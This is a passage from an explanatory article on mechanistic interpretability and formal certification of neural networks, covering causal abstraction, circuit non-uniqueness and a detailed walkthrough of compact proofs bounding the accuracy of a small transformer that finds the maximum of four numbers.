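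r = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
z = (p + q + r)/2

At least two algorithms give the right answer on every input. One checks which number is larger and returns it. The other computes the distance between the numbers, adds it to their sum and halves the result. Now take the base (3, 5) and the source (9, 2), and patch p and q. On the source p is 7 and q is 0, while r keeps its base value of 8, so the network returns 7.5. The distance algorithm does the same, since (7 + 8)/2 = 7.5. The algorithm that checks which number is larger learns from the source that it is the first one, and returns 3. So the network computes a distance and does not select a number, although nobody could tell from its ordinary outputs. (Geiger and colleagues present the selecting algorithm as a valid abstraction of this network, but this pair of inputs rules it out.)

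Geiger and colleagues also built a network by hand for a task whose input is two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm has one variable for each pair. Each shape is one of three kinds, so there are 81 inputs, 81² = 6,561 ways to choose a base and one source, and 81³ = 531,441 ways to choose a base and a separate source for each variable. They used code to confirm that the condition holds in every case. For trained networks, researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of sampled interventions for which the outputs agree.

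Trained networks often spread a piece of information over many neurons, each of which also carries other information. In these cases, researchers apply an alignment map, an invertible transformation of a layer's activations that is usually a rotation, and patch the transformed values instead of single neurons. Distributed alignment search trains the map by gradient descent to make the interchange interventions succeed.

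### Axioms that link each layer to a program

Interchange interventions compare final outputs, so they test the intermediate steps only indirectly. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) tests the steps directly, using ideas from abstract interpretation, which analyses software by running a simplified version of a program on symbols instead of exact values.

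They split the network into blocks t₁ to tₙ and the human-readable program into the same number of steps h₁ to hₙ. A function αᵢ translates the activations after block i into symbols, and a function γᵢ translates symbols back into activations. Let Tᵢ be the first i blocks together, Hᵢ the first i steps, and Rᵢ the blocks after block i. Each axiom requires an equation to hold with probability at least 1 − ε for an input x drawn from a distribution D.

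| Axiom | Equation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = Hᵢ(α₀(x)) | The program has the right symbols after i steps |
| Component equivalence | αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x))) | Step i is right, given what the network had computed before it |
| Prefix replaceability | f(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(Hᵢ(α₀(x)))) | The first i steps can replace the first i blocks without changing the answer |
| Component replaceability | f(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x))))) | Step i alone can replace block i without changing the answer |

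The prefix axioms are necessary because small errors add up. If each of 100 steps is wrong on a different 1% of inputs, the whole program may be wrong on every input, and the component axioms alone cannot rule this out.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer they had trained on 2-SAT. Each input is a formula such as (x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂), but with ten clauses and up to five variables. The transformer has to decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true. It was right on 99.76% of test formulas.

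The network's attention patterns suggested that the first layer collects the two halves of each clause in one place. In the second layer, only 34 of the 512 hidden neurons had a real effect on the answer, and all 34 pushed it towards "satisfiable". Each of these neurons responded to formulas that are true under particular assignments of the five variables, which have 32 possible assignments in total. The proposed program therefore has three steps: read the clauses, try assignments, and answer "satisfiable" if any of the 34 neurons' tests succeeds.

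The first step matched the network on every test formula, but replacing the first layer with it changed up to 4.2% of the answers, because the translation back into activations discards some information. For the second step, Palumbo and colleagues tried two descriptions of the neurons. In the simple one, a neuron fires if the formula is true under at least one assignment on a list. The other uses decision trees, which can also represent assignments that make a neuron less active. The simple description got the pattern of active neurons wrong on up to 31% of formulas, and the decision trees on up to 18%. But when the program replaced everything up to that point, the simple version changed at most 0.29% of the answers and the decision trees 1.3%. A program can therefore predict a network's outputs almost perfectly while often being wrong about what happens inside it. These results also required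 setting active neurons to an artificially high value when translating back into activations. Without this, the simple version changed 13.5% of the answers.

The second test case was a well-known earlier analysis of a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113 (the sum wraps around to 0 when it reaches 113). According to that analysis, the network turns the numbers into angles and adds them with trigonometric identities. The middle step matched perfectly when Palumbo and colleagues counted two states as equal if they had the same effect on the rest of the computation, but never when they compared the states' numerical values, rounded to one decimal place. So whether an interpretation meets the axioms can depend on how strictly someone defines "equal".

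### A program that takes the network's place

If a circuit is written as complete, ordinary code, the code can replace the whole network. This idea predates current interpretability research. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts work from the 1990s on recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each item to the next. Researchers sorted the hidden states into groups and modelled the networks as finite-state automata, machines that move between a fixed number of states as they read an input.

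Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the process. Tegmark was one of them, and the work was a first step towards the plan that he and Omohundro had proposed. Their system, MIPS, works as follows:

1. It searches for the smallest recurrent network that solves a task without a single test error.
2. It transforms the weights into a simpler form that leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, and rounds weights that are almost whole numbers.
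3. It sorts the hidden states into clusters and labels each cluster with bits or whole numbers, which turns the network into a set of look-up tables.
4. It searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce the tables and writes them out in Python.

For binary addition, the hidden states fell into four clusters, which represented two bits, the current digit of the answer and the carry. MIPS solved 32 of the 62 benchmark tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, the language model that Michaud and colleagues used for comparison, solved 30 from examples but missed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. Language models have since become far better at programming, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest. The benchmark also excluded any task that the recurrent networks had failed to learn perfectly.

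*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova et al., 2026) does something similar for transformers. RASP is a family of small programming languages whose operations resemble those of a transformer. The paper rewrites each transformer as a long RASP program, then uses patching to find a short part that is enough to do the task. This often produced a simple, readable program when the transformer was small and had learned a method that also worked on inputs longer than those it was trained on.

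If people keep using the network instead of the extracted program, the program is another circuit model of the network, and a certificate still needs a bound on how closely the program matches the network.

### Tests and theorems

Each of these definitions can be stated for all inputs, but researchers nearly always check them on a sample of inputs. Circuit error, interchange intervention accuracy and the values of ε in the 2-SAT study are all measured this way. They are evidence that a circuit is right, but they cannot serve as the correspondence bound in a certificate.

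The same is true of causal scrubbing, a more systematic test that Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022. A researcher first states, for each component, which differences between inputs should matter for that component. The test then replaces each component's activation with the one it has on another input, chosen at random from those that should make no difference, and measures how much worse the model performs. If a researcher claimed that c does not matter in the three-unit network, the test would take c from a random x. With inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1, the output changes by about 0.067 on average, but a proof has to use the change for the worst pair of inputs, which is 0.2.

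An average can also hide a much bigger problem. Suppose the network has a fourth unit, d = ReLU(1000x − 999), which it adds to the output. The unit is zero until x reaches 0.999 and then rises to 1 at x = 1, where the output is 2.2, above the limit of 1.5. A tester who tries 1,000 random inputs has a 61% chance of never seeing d active. A correct correspondence bound must account for d because it has to hold for every x in the range. Adding d raises the bound from 0.2 to 1.2, and certification fails, as it should.

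The first step of the 2-SAT program matched the network on all 80,000 test formulas, so Palumbo and colleagues conclude with 95% confidence that the two differ on fewer than 0.004% of formulas. This bound applies to formulas drawn at random in the same way as the test set, and it doesn't guarantee a match on every one of the more than 10¹⁶ formulas that the transformer can receive.

If a claim can be tested on every possible input, testing can prove it. Geiger and colleagues did this for their handmade network. The modular-addition transformer has 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so anyone could check its axioms on all of them too. For larger input sets, a proof has to cover many inputs at once. Palumbo and colleagues could do this for the program because their descriptions of the neurons are logical expressions. They used the automated solver Z3 to check whether those descriptions would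 handle every 2-SAT formula correctly. Their evidence that the program matches the transformer comes only from samples of inputs.

### How a property passes from the circuit to the network

Given a correspondence bound, a property such as "the output is at most 1.5" holds for the network if the circuit's output stays at least δ below the limit. Classifiers and language models need a slightly longer argument because they choose the answer with the highest score, or logit.

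Let fₖ(x) be the network's logit for answer k, gₖ(x) the circuit's logit, and t the correct answer. Assume that

|fₖ(x) − gₖ(x)| ≤ δ, for every answer k and every x in Z.

In the worst case, the network's logit for the correct answer is δ lower than the circuit's, and its logit for a wrong answer is δ higher:

fₜ(x) ≥ gₜ(x) − δ
fₖ(x) ≤ gₖ(x) + δ

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

fₜ(x) − fₖ(x) ≥ gₜ(x) − gₖ(x) − 2δ.

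If the circuit scores the correct answer more than 2δ above every other answer, the right-hand side is positive, and the network also chooses the correct answer.

For example, if a circuit gives the correct answer a logit of 7.0 and the two wrong answers 5.5 and 2.0, the correct answer leads by 1.5. When δ is 0.6, the lead must exceed 1.2, which it does. At worst, the network's logits for the top two answers are 6.4 and 6.1. When δ is 0.8, the lead must exceed 1.6, and the proof fails because the network's logits could be 6.2 and 6.3. The network may still be right on this input, but the bound is too loose to prove it.

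The factor of 2 often makes the required lead larger than necessary. Suppose the remainder adds between 2.0 and 2.3 to every logit. Then δ is 2.3, and the circuit's lead would have to exceed 4.6. But the gap between any two logits changes by at most 0.3, because the remainder adds nearly the same amount to each. If the prover bounds the gaps directly, the lead only has to exceed 0.3.

The argument extends to average accuracy:

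accuracy of f ≥ Pr(x is in Z and the circuit's correct answer leads by more than 2δ)

If a circuit is right on 99% of inputs but gives the right answer a lead of more than 2δ on only 94%, the certificate guarantees that the network's accuracy is at least 94%. A proof that a program and a network disagree on at most a share ε of inputs would also guarantee a minimum accuracy, because the network's accuracy could then be no more than ε below the program's.

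### Many circuits for one network

None of this requires the circuit to be the only one that fits, and there is strong evidence that it usually isn't. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They kept the network this small so that they could check every possible circuit.

They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour without error. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to read its neurons as logic gates that fitted the activations, or more than 45,000 interpretations in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

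When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Networks that had to learn several logic gates at once had fewer interpretations, but usually still many. Preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

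These are toy networks, and the problem may be milder in large ones. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) looks for alternative circuits in real models and finds them often when the model's confidence in its answer is low, but less often when it is high. However, *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. This is one motivation for methods that discover circuits with provable guarantees.

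*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains how several circuits can all be right. Its title refers to a study from 2009, in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" related to the people's emotions because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper's smallest example is a network with one input X, which is 0 or 1, and two units that copy it:

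A = X
B = X
Y = A or B

When units outside the circuit are patched to zero, A alone, B alone, and A and B together all reproduce the network's output exactly. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't settle which is right, because A and B are interchangeable. Interventions can distinguish the circuits. If X is 0 and A is set to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Only the circuit with both units matches the network under every such intervention. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the candidate circuits.

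The paper also recommends running every interpretability method on a network with random weights, where there is nothing to find. In one experiment, a simple classifier used the activations of the language model BERT to predict whether film reviews were positive. It did much better than chance at every layer, but not significantly better than the same classifier did on 100 randomly initialized copies of BERT.

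### When interventions match too easily

Causal abstraction seems to offer a way out, since interchange interventions can tell algorithms apart. But this depends on which alignment maps a researcher allows. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any invertible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, under these assumptions:

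- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Every output is reachable from every layer by some choice of activations.
- The network has enough neurons to accommodate the algorithm's variables.

The theorem holds because the activations in each layer still identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can decode the input from them, look up what the algorithm would do, and set activations that make the network do the same, in which case the map rather than the network implements the algorithm.

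Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice. In their language task, a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. Models with random weights could not do the task at all, yet they reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% when the map was complex. The maps failed on names missing from their training data, so testing on new kinds of input offers some protection. With simple linear maps, the accuracy followed the models' real ability much more closely.

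Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) later found in *Parasite Features* that even linear alignment maps can make a model appear to use information it ignores. They imagine a language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are", and add one neuron that records whether the subject of the sentence is male or female. No other part of the model uses this neuron, so the model's behavior does not change. An alignment map can still combine the neuron with the direction in the activations that controls the verb. Swapping "man" for "woman" along the combined direction then turns "is" into "are", as if the model used gender to choose the verb. In experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, distributed alignment search found such false connections in real models. Passing interchange tests is necessary but not sufficient for a description of a network to be correct.

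### What a certificate needs from its circuit

A correspondence bound can be sound even when the circuit is not unique. In the example with A and B, one prover can use A as the circuit and another can use B. Each can show that their circuit equals Y for both values of X, and so obtain a valid proof that Y always equals X. Having several circuits is useful because the prover can pick the one that gives the shortest proof or the tightest bound. Complicated alignment maps aren't a danger either, because the bound compares the outputs of the unmodified network with those of the circuit and uses no map that could carry out the algorithm itself.

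Uniqueness does matter for claims about why a network behaves as it does. Deleting A will not stop the behaviour, because it continues through B, even though the proof that uses A might suggest that A causes the output.

The choice of circuit also matters for inputs that the proof does not cover. On the range from 0 to 1, both |x| and x are within 0.2 of the three-unit network's output, so a certificate for that range could use either as the circuit. At x = −1, the network outputs 1, while |x| gives 1 and x gives −1, but the certificate provides no basis for choosing between them there.

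*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines what happens when a developer relies on a circuit to explain a system to a regulator, as developers may one day have to do. It varies seven choices in the analysis that an expert could reasonably make either way, and traces their effect on the resulting regulatory statement. The resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so they were not just different depictions of the same mechanism. A developer who instead filed a correspondence bound could say less about how the system works, but a regulator could check the proof without agreeing with any of those choices.

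## A worked proof: a transformer that finds the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues were the first to use a circuit in a trained transformer to prove something about the whole network's accuracy. Their task is so small that a computer can check every possible input in about a minute, so they didn't need a proof to learn the accuracy. They wanted to find out whether knowing how a network works allows a proof that takes less computation than running the network on every input.

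### The task and the network

The network takes a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences, all equally likely. The specification is a minimum average accuracy across these sequences.

The network is a transformer with one layer, one attention head, no MLP layers and no biases. It represents each of the 64 possible tokens as a vector of 32 numbers and adds a second vector that depends on the token's position. It outputs 64 logits at the last position, one for each possible answer. The token in that position is called the query token.

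Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points. Training each copy used 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the possible ones, and took less than an hour on one processor. The copies averaged 99.92% accuracy over all sequences, or about 13,000 wrong answers out of 16.8 million.

### How the network finds the maximum

The softmax in the attention head is the only nonlinear step, so the network's logits are a fairly simple sum:

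logits = (share₁ × copy₁ + … + share₄ × copy₄) + direct path

The QK circuit sets the attention shares, the OV circuit supplies the copy terms, and the direct path carries the query token to the output, bypassing the head. Multiplying out the weight matrices gives a 64-by-64 table for each part, plus two small tables for the effects of position.

The attention table has a row for each query token and a column for each token the head can attend to. Gross and colleagues analysed it with a singular value decomposition, which writes a table as a sum of components, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. A component's singular value measures its size. The largest singular value averaged 7,800 and the second largest only 13, so the table is very nearly a single component, or "rank one". The column in that component is almost constant, so the query token hardly affects the scores.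 The row rises steadily, adding about 1.24 to the score each time the number goes up by one. Softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between attention weights, so each step up multiplies the attention by e^1.24, or about 3.4.

In the sequence 5, 40, 12, 38, the head therefore gives 40 92% of its attention, about twelve times as much as it gives 38. In 39, 40, 39, 39, it gives 40 only about 53%, so sequences with close runners-up are the hard ones.

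In the copying table, the largest entry in each row is on the diagonal for numbers from about 7 upwards, so attending to 40 raises the logit for 40 more than any other. Entries off the diagonal are about 22 lower on average. Copying is unreliable for the smallest numbers, but only one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of numbers below 7.

The direct path and the position tables are small in comparison. When Gross and colleagues patched the positional part of the attention scores to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. The circuit therefore attends to larger numbers and copies them. The patching result is good evidence for this, but it doesn't yet prove anything about accuracy.

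### A program and an argument

The two pieces of Gross's certificates are a program C and a mathematical argument Q that, for every possible set of weights W,

C(W) ≤ accuracy of the network with weights W.

The full proof is Q together with a record of running C on the network. Q is short compared with even a list of the weights, so Gross and colleagues measure proof length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. They don't count the work of studying the network or finding any hints that C uses.

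A program that returns zero for every network satisfies the inequality, but its bound is vacuous. A program that runs the network on every sequence can return the exact accuracy. A program can also run the network on half of the sequences, count the right answers, and treat the other half as wrong, which certifies an accuracy of about 50%. Certified accuracy therefore grows linearly with compute, and Gross and colleagues use this line as the baseline for proofs that use no understanding of the network. They hypothesize that a prover who understands the network can do better.

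### Pessimal ablation

To beat the baseline, C has to cover many sequences with one calculation, which means ignoring some of the differences between them. A proof has to cover the worst case, while ordinary patching measures only typical behavior. C therefore uses pessimal ablation, which gives the ignored parts whatever values hurt performance most. If the network still gets the right answer with those values, it does so on every sequence in the group.

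Suppose the largest number is 45, and the head puts the logit for 45 at least 9 above every other logit. The direct path can reduce this lead by an amount that depends on the query token. C can compute once that no query token reduces any lead by more than 5, instead of going through the query tokens again for each largest number. The lead for 45 is then at least 4, so the model's answer is correct.

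This saves work but can make the bound too pessimistic. For example, the most damaging query token might be 60, which can't occur in a sequence whose largest number is 45, but the proof still allows for that combination. Such impossible combinations account for most of the accuracy that the shorter proofs fail to certify.

### The brute-force proof

The simplest program runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences. Q is trivial because C computes the accuracy directly. The bound is exact, at 99.92% on average, and takes about 2⁴⁷ operations to compute. Each additional number in the sequence multiplies the number of inputs by 64, so this method soon becomes infeasible.

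### The cubic proof

Gross told AXRP that he first chooses how long a proof may be, then looks for the division into cases that captures as much of the network's variation as that length allows. If the length can grow as the cube of the vocabulary size, C can go through every combination of three tokens: the largest number m, the query token q, and one other.

Most sequences contain four different numbers, so this is enough only because of a property that the paper calls convexity. To see why it holds, ignore position for now, and fix m, q and one wrong answer w. For each token t in the sequence, let a(t) be its attention score and v(t) the amount by which copying it favours w over m. Let s be the amount by which the direct path favours w over m. The logit for w minus the logit for m is then

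s + share₁ × v(t₁) + … + share₄ × v(t₄).

Each share is exp(a(t)) divided by the same positive total, and the shares add up to one. Multiplying by that total therefore doesn't change the sign, and the network prefers m to w exactly when

h(t₁) + h(t₂) + h(t₃) + h(t₄) < 0, where h(t) = exp(a(t)) × (v(t) + s).

In the sequence 12, 30, 45, 20, m is 45 and q is 20. Its sum is the average of the sums for 12, 12, 45, 20 and 30, 30, 45, 20, so if both of those are negative, its sum is too. The network therefore gets 12, 30, 45, 20 right if it gets the other two right.

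Gross and colleagues call a sequence pure if it contains at most three distinct tokens: the largest, the query token and one other. C checks only pure sequences and uses the results to count the other sequences that the network must also get right. For sequences with m = 45, q = 20 and two further tokens below 45, C tests each number from 0 to 44 as the other token. Suppose 44 of the 45 pass. The network is then right on every sequence whose two further tokens come from those 44. The 45 can be in any of three positions, so this covers 3 × 44² = 5,808 of the 3 × 45² = 6,075 sequences of this form. Over the whole input space, C makes about 179,000 checks of this kind instead of 16.8 million.

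Position complicates the real calculation. C checks the two most extreme orders of the tokens and uses the worst effect that the positional part of the copying step could have at any position. To save time, it also chooses the worst wrong answer separately for the direct path and for each token the head attends to. Its worst case can therefore combine effects that favor several different wrong answers, although the model would fail only if a single wrong answer scored higher than the right one.

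The cubic proof certifies 95.31% on average and takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force. By the paper's estimates, the same number of operations would be enough to run the network on only a handful of sequences, so the baseline bound would be practically zero. Knowing the network's structure clearly helps here. But the proof fails to cover about 770,000 sequences that the network gets right. Running the network on just the uncovered sequences would give its exact accuracy with about a twentieth of the computation brute force needs.

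### The sub-cubic proofs

The sub-cubic proofs are shorter still because they go through pairs of tokens instead of every combination of three. They make up for the lost detail by using more of what is known about the circuit.

They rely first on how quickly attention falls off below the largest number. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied in detail, attending only to the largest number typically puts the right answer at least 7 logits ahead, while attending only to some other token could typically put a wrong answer about 43 logits ahead. But a token one step below the maximum gets about a third as much attention as the maximum does, which reduces the 43 to about 13. The figure falls to about 1.1 for a token three steps below and about 0.3 for a token four steps below. At that distance it hardly matters which token it is, so C can group all tokens at least some gap g below the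 maximum and assume the most harmful content found anywhere in the group.

C counts a sequence as a failure if another number is less than g below the maximum but not equal to it. This gives up about 6.9% of sequences. The best gap is usually between 1 and 5. C receives a table of gaps as a hint that it only has to verify, so computing the table doesn't count towards the proof length. The obvious way to compute it takes longer than the whole brute-force proof, though Gross and colleagues expect that it would be easy to speed up.

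#### The mean+diff trick

C also has to add up quantities that share a variable. Suppose the lead of the right answer is f(x, y) + g(y, z), and C needs its smallest possible value. Roughly speaking, x might be the query token, y a wrong answer and z the largest number. Going through all three variables takes 64³, or about 262,000, combinations. Looking at f and g separately takes only 2 × 64², or about 8,200. A small example shows what can go wrong:

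| | f at x = 1 | f at x = 2 | g at z = 1 | g at z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = A | 10 | 11 | −8 | −6 |
| y = B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The true minimum lead is 10 − 8 = 2, so the right answer always stays ahead. Minimising f and g separately gives 0 and −8, which guarantees only that the lead is at least −8, so the proof fails. This bound is too low because f takes its minimum at y = B and g takes its minimum at y = A.

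The mean+diff trick uses the fact that f depends mostly on y and only slightly on x. C averages f over x, which gives 10.5 for A and 0.5 for B, and adds these averages to g before minimising. The smallest sum is 10.5 − 8 = 2.5. Since f never falls more than 0.5 below its average, the lead is at least 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. The bound is valid for any f and g, but it is tight only if f varies little with x. A prover learns where to apply the trick by studying the network.

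#### Low-rank approximations

The attention table is the product of four weight matrices, and multiplying them out is one of the more compute-intensive steps. Since the table is nearly rank one, C can compute its main components with little computation and bound the remaining error term. The direct path allows a similar shortcut.

Only differences within a row of the error term matter, because adding the same amount to every attention score leaves the shares unchanged. Gross and colleagues limit these differences with what they call the max row-diff trick. If the error term is a product AB, two entries in the same row r can differ by at most

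|A_r1| × spread₁ + |A_r2| × spread₂ + …,

where spreadₖ is the difference between the largest and smallest entries in row k of B. C can compute this without multiplying A by B. The alternative is to use only singular values to limit the error.

The study contains 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof, and 100 sub-cubic proofs. Each sub-cubic proof combines one of ten ways of handling the error in the attention scores with one of five ways of handling the direct path, either with or without mean+diff. The table gives the main results, where v is the vocabulary size (64), k is the sequence length (4) and d is the width (32).

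| Proof | Cost grows as | Operations | Certified accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | vᵏ⁺¹kd | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92 ± 0.15% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | v³k² | 2²⁵ | 95.31 ± 0.87% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 70.2 ± 3.3% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 34.9 ± 8.0% | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank attention | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 2²² | 67.5 ± 3.5% | 2¹² |
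| Low-rank attention, singular values only | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 2²² | 28.4 ± 7.2% | 2¹² |
| Low-rank direct path | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 63.3 ± 6.2% | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank direct path, singular values only | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.0003% | 2¹³ |
| Cheapest attention check | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 31.6 ± 3.7% | 2¹² |

Mean+diff doubles the certified accuracy with about the same amount of compute. The row-difference trick helps even more on the direct path, where singular values alone certify only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. These are probably the sequences that repeat one number four times, such as 45, 45, 45, 45, where the head has no other number to attend to.

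In the last row, C applies the row-difference trick repeatedly through all four matrices of the attention error, so the computation for this step is proportional to the number of weights. The bound falls to less than half the ordinary low-rank proof's bound, because small errors that mostly cancel in the real network can all add up in the worst case.

The low-rank proofs use as many operations as the plain sub-cubic proof, or slightly more. Every sub-cubic row includes the term v²d because C has to multiply out the copying table each time. The low-rank versions show that parts of the proof can take far fewer operations, but the total won't fall until someone finds a shortcut for copying too.

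### Whether understanding shortens proofs

Gross and colleagues compare how much understanding different proofs use by counting unexplained dimensions. These are the numbers someone would still have to compute by treating parts of the network as black boxes, given the structure the proof relies on. The brute-force proof relies on no structure and treats the network as a table of 64 logits for each of 64⁴ sequences, which makes 64⁵ = 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof needs little more than the three tables for attention, copying and the direct path, or about 2¹⁴ numbers in total.

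Across the strategies, proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tend to be shorter. Part of this relationship follows from the definitions, because C has to go through whatever the proof leaves as a black box, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Much of the pattern also comes from the large differences between brute-force, cubic and sub-cubic proofs. Among the sub-cubic proofs in the table, those with the fewest unexplained dimensions are no shorter than the rest.

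The parts of the proof that Gross and colleagues could not shorten are more persuasive, because they correspond to the parts of the model that the team did not understand. For example, they know that the head copies tokens, but not how its weights do this. A perfect copier of 64 independent tokens would need a table of rank 64, but the head's copying table passes through a 32-dimensional space, so its rank is at most 32. The trained weights still make the diagonal entry the largest in nearly every row. Nobody has found a short explanation of how, so C has to compute all 4,096 entries.

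### Whether a more faithful circuit gives a better bound

The 151 networks differ in how well the rank-one description fits their attention tables. On average, the first singular value is about 620 times the second, with a standard deviation of 130. Gross and colleagues could therefore keep the proof strategy fixed and see whether a better fit led to a tighter bound.

It did, to a moderate degree. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the fitted line is

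certified accuracy ÷ true accuracy = 0.44 + 0.00020 × (first singular value ÷ second singular value).

A network with an average ratio has a predicted value of 0.56, and a ratio one standard deviation higher raises that by only 0.026. The ratio accounts for 41% of the variation between networks, and for 22% to 42% when the networks are trained on longer sequences or a larger vocabulary. Faithfulness evidently matters, but other differences between the networks matter too.

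Across all the strategies combined, the relationship reverses, and proofs that use more understanding have looser bounds. Gross and colleagues identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. A proof that uses more understanding replaces more of the network with a simplified description, and each simplification loses some detail. Between proofs of similar length, better understanding still gives a tighter bound.

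*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations. Gross and colleagues' Max-of-K study shows a limitation of such grades. To a human reader, the most informative fact about the attention table is that scores rise steadily with the size of the number. C never has to use that fact, because even the short proofs can look up the score for every pair of tokens. Gross and colleagues point out that nothing would therefore lead an automated search for compact proofs to find it.

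Writing a proof can also reveal something about the network. Replacing every row of the direct-path table with the average row barely changed the bound, which showed that the direct path hardly depends on the query token. But Gross and colleagues acknowledge that none of the proofs led to a qualitatively new insight into the network.

### From one network to 755

Gross and colleagues also tested whether an explanation of one network carries over to others. They developed their interpretation on one network, then ran the same programs on all 151. The cubic bound had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point across them. None of these runs required a new Q, and rerunning the programs after an update wouldn't require one either.

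They then trained 604 more networks, 151 for each of four harder versions of the task:

| Task | Brute-force operations | Cubic operations | Cubic bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 numbers from 0 to 63 | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 94.1% |
| 10 numbers from 0 to 63 | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 91.4% |
| 10 numbers from 0 to 127 | 2⁹⁶ | 2³¹ | 88.2% |
| 20 numbers from 0 to 63 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 88.4% |

For twenty numbers, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes. Sampling suggests that these networks are about 99.5% accurate. The certified figure is 11 points below this estimate, but it is a guaranteed minimum accuracy across all 64²⁰ possible sequences.

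This was a fairly easy test of transfer, because all the networks had the same basic design and performed versions of the same task, and the 151 that find the largest of four numbers had all learned much the same mechanism. Q would remain valid for a network that found the maximum in some other way, but C might then return a bound close to zero. So a low bound can mean either that the network performs badly or that it doesn't work as the prover expected.

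### What the demonstration leaves out

The network has no MLP blocks, which hold most of the weights in a typical language model, and no layer normalization, which rescales activations between steps. Both add nonlinear operations, and the convexity argument above works only because softmax is the single nonlinear step. The task also has a known correct answer for every input. Gross and colleagues chose the simplest setting they could because formal reasoning is so demanding.

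Even for this network, the result is not quite a certificate in the strict sense. Gross and colleagues only sketch the proofs of some of the sub-cubic theorems, and they don't account for rounding errors in C or in the network, though they expect existing methods could bound them.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the study, discusses it in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. ARC welcomes the clear demonstration that shorter proofs explain more, but considers guarantees of this kind unworkable for large networks, because a prover must allow for every way the parts might interact, including ways that play no role in the behaviour. ARC has also produced a mechanistic estimate for the same network. It roughly follows the cubic proof, but uses a best guess for each error term where the proof assumes the worst. The result comes with no guarantee,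 but it is much closer to the true accuracy than any of the short proofs get.

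## Certifying that a circuit matches the network on every input in a region

Gross and colleagues wrote their mathematical argument by hand, and it works only for networks of one design. Hadad and colleagues find a circuit automatically and use α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 contest, to prove a correspondence bound for it. They prove this bound only for small regions around chosen inputs.

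### What the circuit has to withstand

Let f be the network and C the circuit. Write f_C(z | α) for the circuit's output on input z when everything outside C is patched to the values α. The region Z consists of small boxes, one around each of a few example inputs. A box of radius ε contains every input in which no pixel differs from the example by more than ε. The circuit is input-robust if

|f_C(z | α) − f(z)| ≤ δ, for every z in Z.

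Here the patched values stay fixed, usually at zero, while the input varies. A circuit is patching-robust if it passes the opposite test, in which the input stays fixed at an example x and the patched values vary:

|f_C(x | α) − f(x)| ≤ δ, for every α that the remainder can produce on some input in Z.

The three-unit network illustrates both. With c patched to zero, its correspondence bound of 0.2 already makes the circuit of a and b input-robust on the range from −1 to 1. To test patching robustness at x = 0, where the network outputs 0.1, the verifier lets c take any value from 0 to 1. The patched output then lies between 0 and 0.2, so the circuit is patching-robust there with δ = 0.1.

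### The siamese encoding

An ordinary verifier takes one network, whereas a correspondence bound is about two. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the network and the circuit into one larger network, which they call a siamese encoding:

1. Copy the network, and in the copy fix every component outside C at its patched value.
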